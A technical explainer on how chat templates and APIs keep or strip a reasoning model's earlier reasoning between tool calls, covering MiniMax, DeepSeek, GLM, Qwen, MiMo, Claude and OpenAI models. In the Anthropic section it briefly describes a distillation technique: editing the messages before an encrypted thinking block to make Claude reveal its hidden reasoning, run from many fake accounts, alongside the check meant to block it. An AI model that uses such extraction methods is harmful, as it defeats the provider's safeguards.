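# Passing reasoning back between tool calls in open-weight models

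## How a chat template handles reasoning and tool calls

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. Many reasoning models can also call tools: the model emits a structured request for a search, a calculation or a file edit, a program outside the model carries it out, and the model continues from the result. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run them. Examples include MiniMax-M2 from the Chinese company MiniMax, recent DeepSeek models and the GLM series from Z.ai. On a task that needs several tool calls, such a model typically writes a passage of reasoning before each one. Whether the earlier passages are still in its input at the next call depends on the software around the model, especially on what that software sends back.

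It depends on the software because the model keeps no memory between requests. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* guide describes the company's API, the interface through which other programs reach the model, as "stateless", meaning that the server does not record the context of earlier requests. The client therefore has to send the entire conversation again each time. In the guide's example, a user asks for the highest mountain in the world and then asks "What is the second?" The model can understand the follow-up only because the second request also contains the first question and its answer, Mount Everest. OpenAI also describes each of its text generation requests as independent and stateless. After a tool call, the client likewise sends everything again, with the tool's result at the end.

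### From messages to tokens

The client stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages contain standing instructions, user messages contain what the person typed, assistant messages contain what the model wrote, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls. The *Chat templates* guide from Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open-weight models, stresses that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The chat template, a short script shipped with the model, therefore converts the list into one sequence, with control tokens to mark where each message begins and which role it has.

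Templates differ even between models trained from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. The Mistral template puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the Zephyr template puts a speaker marker before every message. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers would make performance drastically worse. Most templates also add a generation prompt, a few tokens at the end that open a new assistant message. Without these tokens, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

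The template determines the model's input. A client can return every field of every message, but the model receives only the fields that the template prints.

Reasoning has its own markers, an opening and a closing "think" tag. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1-Zero, a precursor of R1, was trained on a prompt instructing it to put its reasoning inside think tags and its answer inside answer tags. Training gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer and a reward for placing the reasoning inside the tags. Many later reasoning models use the same tags, and template writers use them to switch reasoning on and off. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The template for QwQ, the older model, ends its generation prompt with an opening think tag, so every response starts inside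 the reasoning. The Qwen3 template can instead insert an empty pair of tags, after which the model goes straight to the answer.

The model's output is again a single run of text, with reasoning first, then a closing think tag, then a visible answer, a tool call, or both. Most servers split this text before the client sees it. In vLLM, an open-source program for running models, a reasoning parser does the splitting, and the operator selects the parser that fits the model. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* page, the reasoning goes into a field named `reasoning` (formerly `reasoning_content`, the name that DeepSeek's API uses) and the rest goes into `content`. vLLM looks for tool calls only in `content`, so a call that the model drafts in its reasoning and then abandons does not run. However, Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, notes that some models' reasoning arrives inside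 the `content` field.

On the next request, the client and the template have to reverse these steps. The client returns the reasoning in its field, and the template puts the think tags back around it and places it before the tool call it led to. If both do this correctly, the prompt contains the model's earlier output in its original form.

### One conversation, five requests

DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide includes an example of the whole cycle. The client offers the model two tools, one that returns today's date and one that returns the weather for a given city and date. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou.

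In its first response, the model reasons that it needs the date before it can ask for a forecast, writes a sentence telling the user so, and calls the date tool. The client runs the tool, appends the result (19 April 2026) and sends the whole list back. The second response contains a line of reasoning, "Today is 2026-04-19, so tomorrow is 2026-04-20", and a call to the weather tool with that date, but no visible text. The tool returns cloudy skies and 7 to 13°C. The third response has a little more reasoning and then the forecast. Because it has no tool call, the client stops. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model calls the weather tool without calling the date tool again, and answers in the next response.

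A step is one model response, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call, so each of these five responses is a step. A user turn runs from one user message up to the next and includes every tool call in between. The Hangzhou turn has three steps and the Guangzhou turn has two. The tool loop is the sequence of steps and tool results within a single user turn. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. DeepSeek's example labels its steps "Turn 1.1", "Turn 1.2" and so on, and some papers call a step a turn.

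Every step needs its own request, and at every request someone has to decide what becomes of the reasoning from earlier steps. There are three common rules:

- Strip all of it, and leave only the visible text, the tool calls and the tool results.
- Keep it until the next user message, and strip it then. This is the usual form of interleaved thinking.
- Keep it always, across user turns as well. This is preserved thinking.

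Fireworks AI offers all three through one setting, whose values are "disabled", "interleaved" and "preserved". MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM models differ in which of the three they expect.

The table below shows the history in the model's context at the fifth and last request, just before it writes the Guangzhou forecast. The token counts are invented, with more reasoning per step than the one or two sentences in DeepSeek's sample but far less than on a hard task.

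| Part of the history | Strip all | Keep until next user message | Keep always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Question about Hangzhou | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reasoning: the date comes first | – | – | 100 |
| Visible sentence and date call | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Date result | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning: tomorrow is 20 April | – | – | 80 |
| Weather call for Hangzhou | 40 | 40 | 40 |
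| Weather result | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning: the forecast is in | – | – | 60 |
| Hangzhou forecast | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Question about Guangzhou | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reasoning: the date is already known | – | 90 | 90 |
| Weather call for Guangzhou | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Weather result | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Prompt length** | **500** | **590** | **830** |

Under every rule the tool calls and their results stay. In the stripped version the model finds a record of what it did with no record of why: a question, a call, a date, another call, a temperature. (Some templates leave an empty pair of think tags where the reasoning used to be.)

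Losing the reasoning hardly matters for a weather query. Today's date is in the result of the date tool, and tomorrow's date is in the arguments of the first weather call, so the model could skip the date tool for Guangzhou even with all its reasoning gone. The loss matters more in a longer job. Suppose a model looking for a bug suspects two files, rules one out by argument and opens the other. The tool call records only the file it opened. The argument for ruling out the other file is only in the reasoning, so a model that can no longer see it may well repeat it or reach a different conclusion.

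Adding up the prompt at each request gives the following lengths.

| Request | What the model writes next | Strip all | Keep until next user message | Keep always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date call | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 | Weather call for Hangzhou | 280 | 380 | 380 |
| 3 | Hangzhou forecast | 330 | 510 | 510 |
| 4 | Weather call for Guangzhou | 450 | 450 | 690 |
| 5 | Guangzhou forecast | 500 | 590 | 830 |
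| **All five** | | **1,780** | **2,150** | **2,630** |

Within the Hangzhou turn, keeping reasoning until the next user message gives the same prompts as keeping it always. The two rules first differ at the fourth request, where dropping reasoning at the new user message shortens the prompt from 510 tokens to 450, even though the conversation has grown by an answer and a question.

That shrinkage matters because of the prefix cache, where a server stores computation it can reuse when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. In the notation of DeepSeek's *Context Caching* guide, if one request consists of parts A and B and the next of A and C, the server can reuse only the work on A. When the reasoning disappears at the fourth request, the new prompt matches the third only up to the end of the Hangzhou question, and the server has to process everything after that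 point afresh. How much this extra work offsets the saving in tokens depends on the length of the task.

### Where stripping came from

The practice of discarding old reasoning goes back to DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. In the model's API guide, DeepSeek told developers that reasoning from previous rounds is not included in the next round's context. The API returned a 400 (bad request) error if a request included the `reasoning_content` field, so clients had to delete the field before sending the history.

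This was reasonable for the way R1 was used. The same guide lists function calling, the API's name for tool calls, among the unsupported features, and the *DeepSeek-R1* paper names tool use as a limitation because the model could not use search engines or calculators to improve its output. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version. A conversation with R1 was therefore a series of questions and answers in which each passage of reasoning served only one answer. In DeepSeek's sample conversation, the user asks which of 9.11 and 9.8 is greater and then how many Rs there are in "strawberry", and the reasoning about the first question doesn't help with the second. R1's reasoning could also be very long. The API allowed up to 64K tokens for a single response, including reasoning, and a few passages of that size would crowd out the rest of a prompt.

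The chat template followed the same convention. *Deepseek-R1*, KudanTao's proposed edit to the model's files on Hugging Face, reproduces the template in full. One line checks whether an assistant message contains a closing think tag and, if so, keeps only the text after the tag. This line applies only to plain answers. If an assistant message contains a tool call or directly follows a tool result, the template prints the `content` field unchanged, including any think tags. The template never reads a separate reasoning field, so reasoning that a server had already split off was lost in either case.

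The stripping line surprised people who ran the open weights themselves. In *Tokenizer config's `chat_template` removes everything before…*, a discussion thread on one of the smaller models in the R1 family, jamesbraza asked DeepSeek to remove the line or at least document its purpose. The line removed the reasoning traces from any dataset passed through the template.

The convention works badly for tool use. The message after the model's reasoning is normally a tool result, so a rule that discards reasoning when the next round of messages arrives will discard it in the middle of the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on a later DeepSeek model, reports that copying R1's strategy into tool use made the model reason through the entire problem again for each subsequent call. The paper does not quantify the waste at that point, but this repetition means that stripping can use more tokens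 than it saves. The second table leaves out the repeated reasoning because it counts only input tokens and assumes that the model writes the same amount under every rule.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* fixed this by discarding reasoning only when a new user message arrives, not when a tool result does. The tool calls and their results remain even after the reasoning is discarded. The middle column of both tables shows this behavior. Qwen3's template already worked similarly in April 2025. It searches the message list backwards for the latest genuine user message, keeps the reasoning after that point and strips all earlier reasoning. Hugging Face defended both the keeping and the stripping, arguing that stripping saves tokens and prevents "stale" reasoning from leaking into a new task.

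For requests that include tools, DeepSeek now requires clients to return all earlier reasoning, including reasoning from previous user turns, and returns a 400 error if they don't. R1's API returned the same error code when clients sent reasoning back.

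## Which reasoning MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM models expect to get back

The rule for which reasoning to send back can appear in a model's card, the developer's API documentation and the model's chat template. The card and documentation describe what clients should send, but the template can still discard reasoning that clients were supposed to keep. MiniMax-M2's template, for example, discards reasoning that should be kept under the model's published advice. In mid-2026, one page of DeepSeek's API guide gave two different conditions for sending reasoning back.

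### MiniMax-M2: the advice and the template

MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 for coding and other long tasks that use tools. NVIDIA's *minimax-m2* (2025), the page for a copy of the model that NVIDIA hosted, tells clients to keep the think tags in the conversation history in their original format and warns that removing them will hurt performance. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025), a blog post by a member of the team that trained M2 for agent work, says users "must retain the full session history, including the thinking steps".

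The post gives two reasons for an agent to reason between tool calls as well as at the start. On a long task, reasoning only at the start is not enough to keep the model coherent and following its instructions. The model also has to diagnose unexpected tool results, such as errors, before it acts again. MiniMax traced much of the early criticism of M2's performance to clients that had accidentally discarded the reasoning, as they would for a simpler reasoning model. The post gives no figures to support this.

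M2's template keeps less than the advice suggests. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M2 / chat_template.jinja* is a lightly edited copy from Unsloth, a company that repackages open models. A comment in the file reads "Only render reasoning_content if no user message follows", and the code does this in three steps:

1. It goes through the message list once and stores the position of the last message with the user role as `last_user_index`.
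2. For each assistant message, it takes the reasoning from the `reasoning_content` field. If the client didn't send that field, it looks for a closing think tag in `content` and treats the text before the tag as reasoning.
3. It prints the reasoning, inside think tags, only if the message comes after the stored position. The test is `loop.index0 > ns.last_user_index`. For older messages it prints just the visible text and the tool calls.

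In the weather conversation from the previous section, the question about Hangzhou is message 0, the model's three responses are messages 1, 3 and 5, and the tool results are messages 2 and 4. While the model is working on Hangzhou, the last user message is 0, so the template prints the reasoning from messages 1 and 3. Once the question about Guangzhou arrives as message 6, the template omits the Hangzhou reasoning and prints only reasoning from message 7 onward. Tool results have a separate role in this template, so they do not change the stored position of the last user message.

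The published template keeps M2's reasoning in the prompt until the next user message. A client that follows MiniMax's advice sends back more reasoning than the template includes, which does no harm. If a client strips reasoning between tool calls, however, it removes text that the template would have included.

A reader of MiniMax's post asked whether lost reasoning explained why M2, used through a chat program, sometimes gave wrong answers in later rounds to questions it had first answered correctly. For an ordinary chat without tools, the published template suggests otherwise. It drops the reasoning at each new question even if the program returns it. (MiniMax's own API may build its prompts differently.)

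The second step goes wrong when a client leaves the reasoning inside `content` and also sends `reasoning_content` as an empty string. The template treats the empty string as the reasoning, so it never searches `content` and prints it unchanged, think tags included, even for old user turns. The prompt therefore contains all the model's earlier reasoning, most of which the template was written to remove.

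The template does, however, accept a message with no opening tag. M2's generation prompt already ends with that tag, so the model's raw output begins with the reasoning itself and contains only the closing tag. The template needs only the closing tag to separate the reasoning from the rest of the message, and it puts both tags back when it prints the message.

MiniMax continued the series with M2.5 and M2.7. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's report on all three models, describes them as designed for work with hundreds of interleaved reasoning and action steps. M2.5 follows the same rule as before, since MiniMax's *chat template.jinja* for that model has the same test against the last user message. SGLang is another open-source program for running models, and its guide *MiniMax M2.7* recommends a parser that leaves the reasoning in `content`, inside its think tags. A client therefore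 returns the reasoning if it sends `content` back unchanged, but loses it if it removes the tagged text for display and saves the cleaned version as its history.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: until the next user message

DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, follows the same rule as M2's template. DeepSeek adopted it to avoid the repeated reasoning that R1's rule caused.

vLLM implements the rule in a Python function called `drop_thinking_messages`. The function searches backwards for the last message from the user and leaves everything from there on untouched. In every earlier assistant message, it deletes the reasoning and keeps the rest. (It also counts messages with a "developer" role as user messages.) Tool results have their own role in V3.2, so a tool result does not trigger the deletion, unless a framework sends it as a user message.

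The `drop_thinking` setting controls whether this function runs, and it is on by default. Turning it off does not enable preserved thinking, because the function that later writes each message out as text has its own check and prints reasoning only for messages after the last user message. V3.2's script therefore cannot carry reasoning into the next user turn, whatever the client sends.

The script also marks where the old reasoning was by writing a closing think tag, with no opening tag, after each earlier user message and after the tool results of earlier user turns. It writes the same lone tag when thinking is switched off, so in the older part of the history, a step the model reasoned about at length looks the same as one it took without thinking.

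If an assistant message in the current user turn has a tool call but no reasoning, the script prints an empty reasoning block and continues without warning. It raises an error only if the message has neither reasoning nor a tool call. An operator running V3.2 this way could lose the reasoning at every step of a task and see no sign of it except in the model's behavior.

SiliconFlow, which hosts both DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7, asks clients to return `content`, `reasoning_content` and `tool_calls` together, with the reasoning complete, unchanged and in its original order.

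### DeepSeek V4: across user turns when tools are present

DeepSeek changed the rule again with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which its *Change Log* (2026) dates to 24 April 2026. V4-Pro comes with Python scripts, instead of the usual Jinja chat template, to turn the message list into the model's input and parse the output.

According to their documentation, these scripts keep the reasoning from every user turn when a conversation includes tools. DeepSeek explains that the model needs the full context to follow its reasoning across several tool calls. Without tools, the scripts strip reasoning from before the last user message, as in V3.2.

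Before DeepSeek's script prints anything, it checks whether any message in the list carries tool definitions. If one does, the script turns `drop_thinking` off for the whole conversation, even if the client turned it on. The function that prints each message follows this setting, unlike the one in V3.2's script, so the old reasoning reaches the model.

V4 also handles tool results differently, and the V3.2 rule would not have worked with the new format without some other change. V4 has no separate role for tool results, and its script puts them inside user messages before it looks for the last user message. In the weather conversation, the result of the Guangzhou call is message 8, which counts as a user message after the conversion. If the script still dropped reasoning from before the last user message, it would remove all reasoning before message 8, including the reasoning that led to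 the Guangzhou call, and V4 would have the same problem as R1. The only reason DeepSeek gives for keeping the reasoning is the need for context, but the new format may have played a part.

The model can still lose its earlier reasoning if a client removes the tool definitions partway through. Some agents do this at the end of a task to make the model write its answer instead of calling another tool. The history still contains the tool results, but no message carries tool definitions, so the script strips all reasoning from before the latest result and the model writes its final answer without it. With DeepSeek's API, the client can instead prevent further calls by setting `tool_choice` to "none". This looks safer because the tool list stays in the request.

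The text that introduces the tools to the model also changed. In V3.2, it instructed the model to "strongly consider" a thinking block after tool results. In V4's thinking mode, it requires complete reasoning before any tool call or final response.

Programs that run V4 locally can set their own default. The desktop program LM Studio has a "Drop Thinking" switch that is off by default, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Flash* page. DeepSeek's script has the equivalent setting on by default and turns it off only when it finds tools.

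### What triggers DeepSeek's API requirement

In mid-2026, DeepSeek's English API guide gave two different rules for when a client must send reasoning back. Under the first, if the model had called a tool between two user messages, the client had to return the reasoning from between those messages in all later user turns. Otherwise, the client could leave the reasoning out, and the API would ignore it if sent. A later passage on the same page applied the requirement to any request that included the `tools` parameter, which lists the tools the model may call.

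The two passages differ when a client offers tools and the model doesn't use them. Suppose the user in the weather conversation had first asked what the assistant could do, and the model had reasoned and answered without calling a tool. The client could drop that reasoning under the first passage but would have to return it with every later request under the second.

The later and more explicit statement, in DeepSeek's *思考模式*, the Chinese edition of the guide, supports the second version. As of late November 2026, the guide requires reasoning to be passed back whenever a request includes the `tools` parameter, even reasoning from rounds in which the model made no tool call. If a request includes no tools, the API ignores any reasoning it receives. The open V4 script works the same way, because it checks only for tool definitions, not for tool calls.

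The server may reject a narrower set of requests. ClawHub's *DeepSeek V4 Reasoning Bug*, a troubleshooting note, reports the 400 error only after a tool result. According to the note, the server checks whether the `reasoning_content` field is present, not what it contains. Requests without the field failed, even when the reasoning was moved into `content`, but a request with an empty string in the field succeeded. This evidence is weak because the note comes from one user and treats V4-Flash as a model that produces no reasoning, although DeepSeek documents a thinking mode for it.

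A May 2026 bug fix to an open-source coding client supports the point about empty strings. ymonster (2026) found in *fix* that V4 sometimes answers directly and returns an empty string as its reasoning. The client had treated the empty string as no reasoning and deleted the field, and DeepSeek's API then returned the 400 error for later requests. The fix keeps the empty field.

The absence of an error does not prove that the reasoning arrived. If ClawHub's observation is right, a client that fills every `reasoning_content` field with an empty string will never get the 400 error, and the model will never receive its earlier reasoning. The open V4 script also raises no error for missing reasoning and prints an empty block in its place.

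The requirement also covers DeepSeek's newer models. The code in the Chinese guide calls `deepseek-flash`, the API's name for V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026 and updated on 17 October. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, this model also has no Jinja template, and the October update changed the weights but not how the script encodes prompts.

### GLM: three thinking modes

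Z.ai gives names to its thinking modes and lets clients choose between them. *GLM-4.7*, the company's model card for the version that introduced two of the modes, describes them as follows:

- *Interleaved thinking* has been available since GLM-4.5.
- *Preserved thinking* is new in GLM-4.7, and Z.ai intends it for coding agents.
- *Turn-level thinking*, also new in GLM-4.7, lets the client switch thinking on or off for each request in a conversation.

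Interleaved thinking works only if the client returns the reasoning along with the tool results. For preserved thinking, Z.ai asks clients to return all of the reasoning, unedited and in its original order. It warns that changes may reduce the model's performance and use of the prefix cache.

The `clear_thinking` setting controls preserved thinking, and a client that wants to keep old reasoning has to set it to false. The template line that reads the setting is almost the same as MiniMax's. In the version of GLM-5.1's template that Jared Wen edited on Hugging Face, the template prints the reasoning in an assistant message if the client has explicitly set `clear_thinking` to false or if the message comes after the last user message. The first condition adds preserved thinking. The second is the usual rule for interleaved thinking, and it applies whatever the setting.

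To turn on preserved thinking, people who run the open weights have to set `clear_thinking` explicitly. If it is undefined, the first condition fails and this template strips the reasoning from earlier user turns. The client passes the setting to the template through the `chat_template_kwargs` request field. When Z.ai published the GLM-4.7 card, only SGLang supported this configuration.

On Z.ai's own API, preserved thinking for models before GLM-5.4 is on by default at the Coding Plan endpoint, which serves Z.ai's coding subscription, and off by default at the standard API endpoint. From GLM-5.4, `clear_thinking` defaults to false on all endpoints.

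With the new default, a developer who moves from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.4 on the standard endpoint will mainly notice longer prompts if the client already returns the model's reasoning. If it doesn't, the default changes nothing, because the template has no old reasoning to print. Setting `clear_thinking` to true restores the earlier behavior.

The mode also affects how to interpret Z.ai's benchmark results. In the GLM-4.7 model card, Z.ai tells evaluators to turn on preserved thinking for τ²-Bench, which tests conversations between an agent, its tools and a simulated user, and for Terminal Bench 2, which tests command-line work. GLM-4.7 scored 87.4 on τ²-Bench and 41.0 on Terminal Bench 2, against 75.2 and 24.5 for GLM-4.6. Repeating the tests on the standard endpoint with default settings departs from Z.ai's recommendation and could well give lower scores. The two models differ in many other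 ways, so the gains over GLM-4.6 do not show how much preserved thinking contributes.

Turn-level thinking needed a change in how the template switches thinking off. GLM-4.6's *chat template.jinja* switched thinking off by adding "/nothink" to the end of every user message, including old ones. Switching it off for one question therefore changed the conversation from its first message onwards, so the prefix cache could not be reused. GLM-5's *chat template.jinja* prints user messages without the added text. In GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, clients cannot switch thinking off.

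### Qwen and Xiaomi MiMo

Newer Qwen models add a setting, `preserve_thinking`, that keeps the reasoning from earlier user turns, which Qwen3's template always stripped. According to Fireworks AI's documentation for Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8, the setting also makes the template put an empty think block into any earlier assistant message without reasoning. Assistant messages after the last user message get a think block in every mode, but the block is empty if a client asks Fireworks to disable reasoning history altogether. Missing reasoning therefore causes no error, and the prompt shows a step that appears to have involved no thinking.

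Xiaomi's MiMo models follow a rule close to DeepSeek's. Xiaomi's *[Important Notice]Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* applies when thinking is on and the history contains tool calls. The client must then return the reasoning for each assistant message that contains a tool call, in all later user turns, or the API returns a 400 error. DeepSeek's current guide also covers conversations in which the client offered tools but the model never used them, while Xiaomi's notice does not. Xiaomi says missing reasoning can make the model follow instructions less well and hallucinate more, but gives no measurements. The notice covers five models, from MiMo-V2-Flash to MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and its sample conversation dates from May 2026.

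### The rules side by side

The table gives the rules at the start of December 2026, with release dates for the MiniMax and DeepSeek models where a single date applies. "Within the user turn" means the steps of one tool loop. The last column describes what happens when a client leaves out reasoning that the rule would have kept.

| Model | Kept within the user turn | Kept across user turns | Switch | If reasoning is missing |
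|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 (October 2025), M2.5 | Yes | No, in the published templates; MiniMax still advises M2 users to keep the full history | None in the template | No error from the template; MiniMax warns of worse performance |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Yes | No | `drop_thinking`, but turning it off does not restore old reasoning | vLLM's script prints an empty block before a tool call |
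| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) and V4.1-Flash (September 2026), request with tools | Yes | Yes | The `tools` parameter | DeepSeek's API returns a 400 error, though an empty string may pass |
| The same DeepSeek models, request without tools | No tool loop | No | The `tools` parameter | Nothing; the API ignores old reasoning |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 | Yes | No | None for old reasoning | The model loses its earlier reasoning |
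| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.3 | Yes | By default on the Coding Plan endpoint only | `clear_thinking`; false keeps old reasoning | Possibly worse performance and less use of the prefix cache |
| GLM-5.4 and later | Yes | Yes, by default on all endpoints | `clear_thinking`; true removes old reasoning | Possibly worse performance and less use of the prefix cache |
| Qwen 3.6, Qwen 3.8 | Yes | If the setting is on | `preserve_thinking` | The template prints an empty think block |
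| Xiaomi MiMo-V2 and V2.5 (notice from May 2026) | Yes | Yes, for messages with tool calls | None in Xiaomi's notice | Xiaomi's API returns a 400 error |

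## How Anthropic and OpenAI carry reasoning between tool calls

Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT) also want a model's earlier reasoning sent back with each tool result. Unlike the open-weight developers, they do not let the client read the raw reasoning. The client holds either an encrypted copy or an identifier for a copy on the company's server. The server builds the model's input from that copy, following rules described only in the documentation.

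### Anthropic's signed thinking blocks

An assistant message in Anthropic's API is a list of content blocks, which can hold text, tool calls or thinking. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's main guide to the feature, each thinking block has a `thinking` field for readable text and a `signature` field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.

A separate model writes the readable summary in the `thinking` field. On most recent Claude models, the field is empty unless the client asks for the summary. An empty field doesn't affect the next request, because the server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning into the prompt. The server ignores any text a client writes into an empty field. It also uses the signature to check that Claude generated the block.

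Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example in which a user asks how much revenue 150 units sold at $50 each bring in, and how that compares with average monthly revenue. Claude thinks, calls a calculator and gets 7,500. It thinks again, queries a database and gets 5,200. After thinking a third time, it answers that revenue is 44% above average. The client's second request must include the first thinking block along with the calculator call, and its third request must include the first two thinking blocks. Without interleaved thinking, Claude would think only before the calculator call. Claude Haiku 4.5 still works that way. Newer models interleave automatically in adaptive mode, in which the model determines when and how much it thinks.

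Anthropic treats a tool loop as a single response that pauses while the model waits for a tool, so the thinking must still be there when the response resumes. The client must return the thinking blocks complete and unmodified. If the latest assistant message contains consecutive thinking blocks, the client cannot reorder them, edit them or drop only some of them. Outside tool use, the client may omit thinking from earlier user turns, but it cannot remove a block between two others that it keeps.

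Clients can easily lose two kinds of block. When Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons, the API returns a `redacted_thinking` block with encrypted data and no readable text. A client that collects only `thinking` blocks drops it. Several recent models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent, and these arrive as thinking blocks. The client receives a summary of the update, but the model gets the full update back if the client returns the block.

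If a thinking block differs from what the API sent, the request fails with a 400 error. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* notes that the mismatch can be in any assistant message, although the error text points to the latest one. Missing blocks are harder to catch. The older manual mode, in which the client sets a token budget for thinking, requires the last assistant turn to begin with a thinking block. Adaptive mode does not, since the model may have skipped thinking on an easy step. A client in adaptive mode can therefore drop every block without seeing an error, but Anthropic warns that the reasoning is still lost.

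A client can also lose reasoning without an error by switching thinking on or off between a tool call and its result. The API accepts the request but disables thinking for it and strips any thinking from the current loop that the client sent back. The client can find out only by checking the response for thinking blocks.

### Which earlier blocks Claude models keep

Anthropic advises clients to return every thinking block and let the server filter them. For Sonnet 4.5, earlier Sonnet and Opus models, and all Haiku models up to 4.5, the server strips earlier thinking blocks when a new user message arrives, keeping only those from the current user turn. This API also puts tool results in user messages, but they do not trigger the stripping. MiniMax-M2's template produces the same outcome.

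Anthropic changed the default with Opus 4.5, in November 2025. That model and all later Opus models keep the thinking from every earlier user turn, as do Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5, and the more capable Fable and Mythos models. In the weather conversation from the first section, Sonnet 4.5 would answer the Guangzhou question without its Hangzhou reasoning, while Sonnet 4.6 would still have all of that reasoning, even with identical client code.

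Anthropic keeps the blocks mainly to preserve the prefix cache, which survives a new user message if nothing is removed from the history. The company also says that keeping them does not harm performance, but gives no measurements. The kept blocks take up context space. Anthropic bills thinking as output at its full length, not the summary's, and bills it again as input in each later request that keeps it. Blocks that the server strips are not billed as input. A client can override the default in either direction with the `clear_thinking_20251015` setting.

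### What a thinking block is tied to

Claude models cannot all use each other's thinking. On Anthropic's own API, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Opus 5.5 up to Fable 5.1, but after a move from Fable 5.1 down to Opus 5.5, it cannot use its reasoning while Opus is answering. The server drops the unusable blocks without returning an error or billing for them. It does not alter the client's stored history, so Fable 5.1 gets its blocks back when the conversation returns to it. For this reason, Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* tells clients neither to remove thinking when they switch models nor to keep a separate history for each model.

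Every Claude model can use thinking blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and earlier Opus and Sonnet models, but only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can use blocks from Fable 5.2. If a model refuses a request, the API may pass the request to a fallback model, which always answers without the refusing model's thinking.

Z.ai uses "preserved thinking" to mean keeping reasoning from earlier user turns, while Anthropic uses it to mean a set of conditions that a returned thinking block must meet. The main one is a prefix check, in which the server checks whether the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message are the same as when the model wrote the block. If something has changed, every thinking block after the change fails.

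If an agent writes the current time into its system prompt at each request, every thinking block in the history becomes invalid, because the system prompt comes before all of them. If the agent instead inserts a reminder after the Hangzhou forecast and removes it one request later, the Hangzhou thinking stays valid, and only the blocks written after the reminder become invalid. With an open model, either edit would only reduce reuse of the prefix cache.

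A failed check can return a 400 error. If the client sends a beta header and sets `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block`, the server removes the affected blocks and continues instead. The response then lists what the server dropped.

The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On those four models, an agent could run without errors on a developer's old account but produce errors when a customer runs the same code on a new one.

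The check is meant to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help-centre article with the same title as the developer guide, explains that encryption alone did not protect the reasoning, because a user who altered the messages before a block could get Claude to reveal it in its visible output. Anthropic describes such edits as a common technique in large distillation campaigns, some of which use thousands of fake accounts. The company also restricts moving reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards, which probably explains the one-way switches between Fable and Opus.

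Honest clients can also fail the check if they summarise old messages when the context fills up, add temporary reminders, or change the tool list partway through a task, as many agents do. Anthropic offers server-side replacements, including one for summarising old messages and one for changing tools. It calls dropping the reasoning blocks a stopgap, because it can greatly increase output tokens. That fits DeepSeek's observation that a model without its earlier reasoning works through the problem again.

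However, the prefix check examines only the thinking blocks that a client sends back, so it does not detect when a client removes all thinking from the history.

Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or a linked account. The server silently drops them in any other account. Anthropic gives privacy as one reason, since a leaked transcript could otherwise expose the contents of the encrypted reasoning. The rule also stops distillers from carrying saved transcripts to a new account after a ban.

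### Why Chat Completions cannot carry OpenAI's reasoning

OpenAI has two APIs for generating text. The older one, Chat Completions, takes a list of messages and returns a new message, and most servers for open models imitate its format. OpenAI never defined a place for reasoning in that format. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) explains that the company's published specifications have no rule for this because its hosted models do not expose their raw reasoning. Others added the `reasoning_content` field in DeepSeek's API and the `reasoning` field in vLLM.

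An OpenAI model can reason before a tool call in Chat Completions, but the client receives no form of that reasoning that it could send back. On the next request, the model gets the tool call and its result without the reasoning, as if the client had stripped it.

OpenAI has largely stopped supporting reasoning with tool calls in Chat Completions for its newest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra accept tool calls only through the newer Responses API. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still allow them in Chat Completions, but only with reasoning effort set to "none".

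### Reasoning items in the Responses API

The Responses API returns a list of items instead of a single message. Reasoning, function calls and visible messages are separate items, listed in the order the model produced them. As with Claude, the client can request a summary of the reasoning but not the reasoning itself.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that when a model makes several tool calls in a row, the client should return all reasoning items, function calls and function outputs since the last user message. A client that shortens its history to save space should leave those items untouched.

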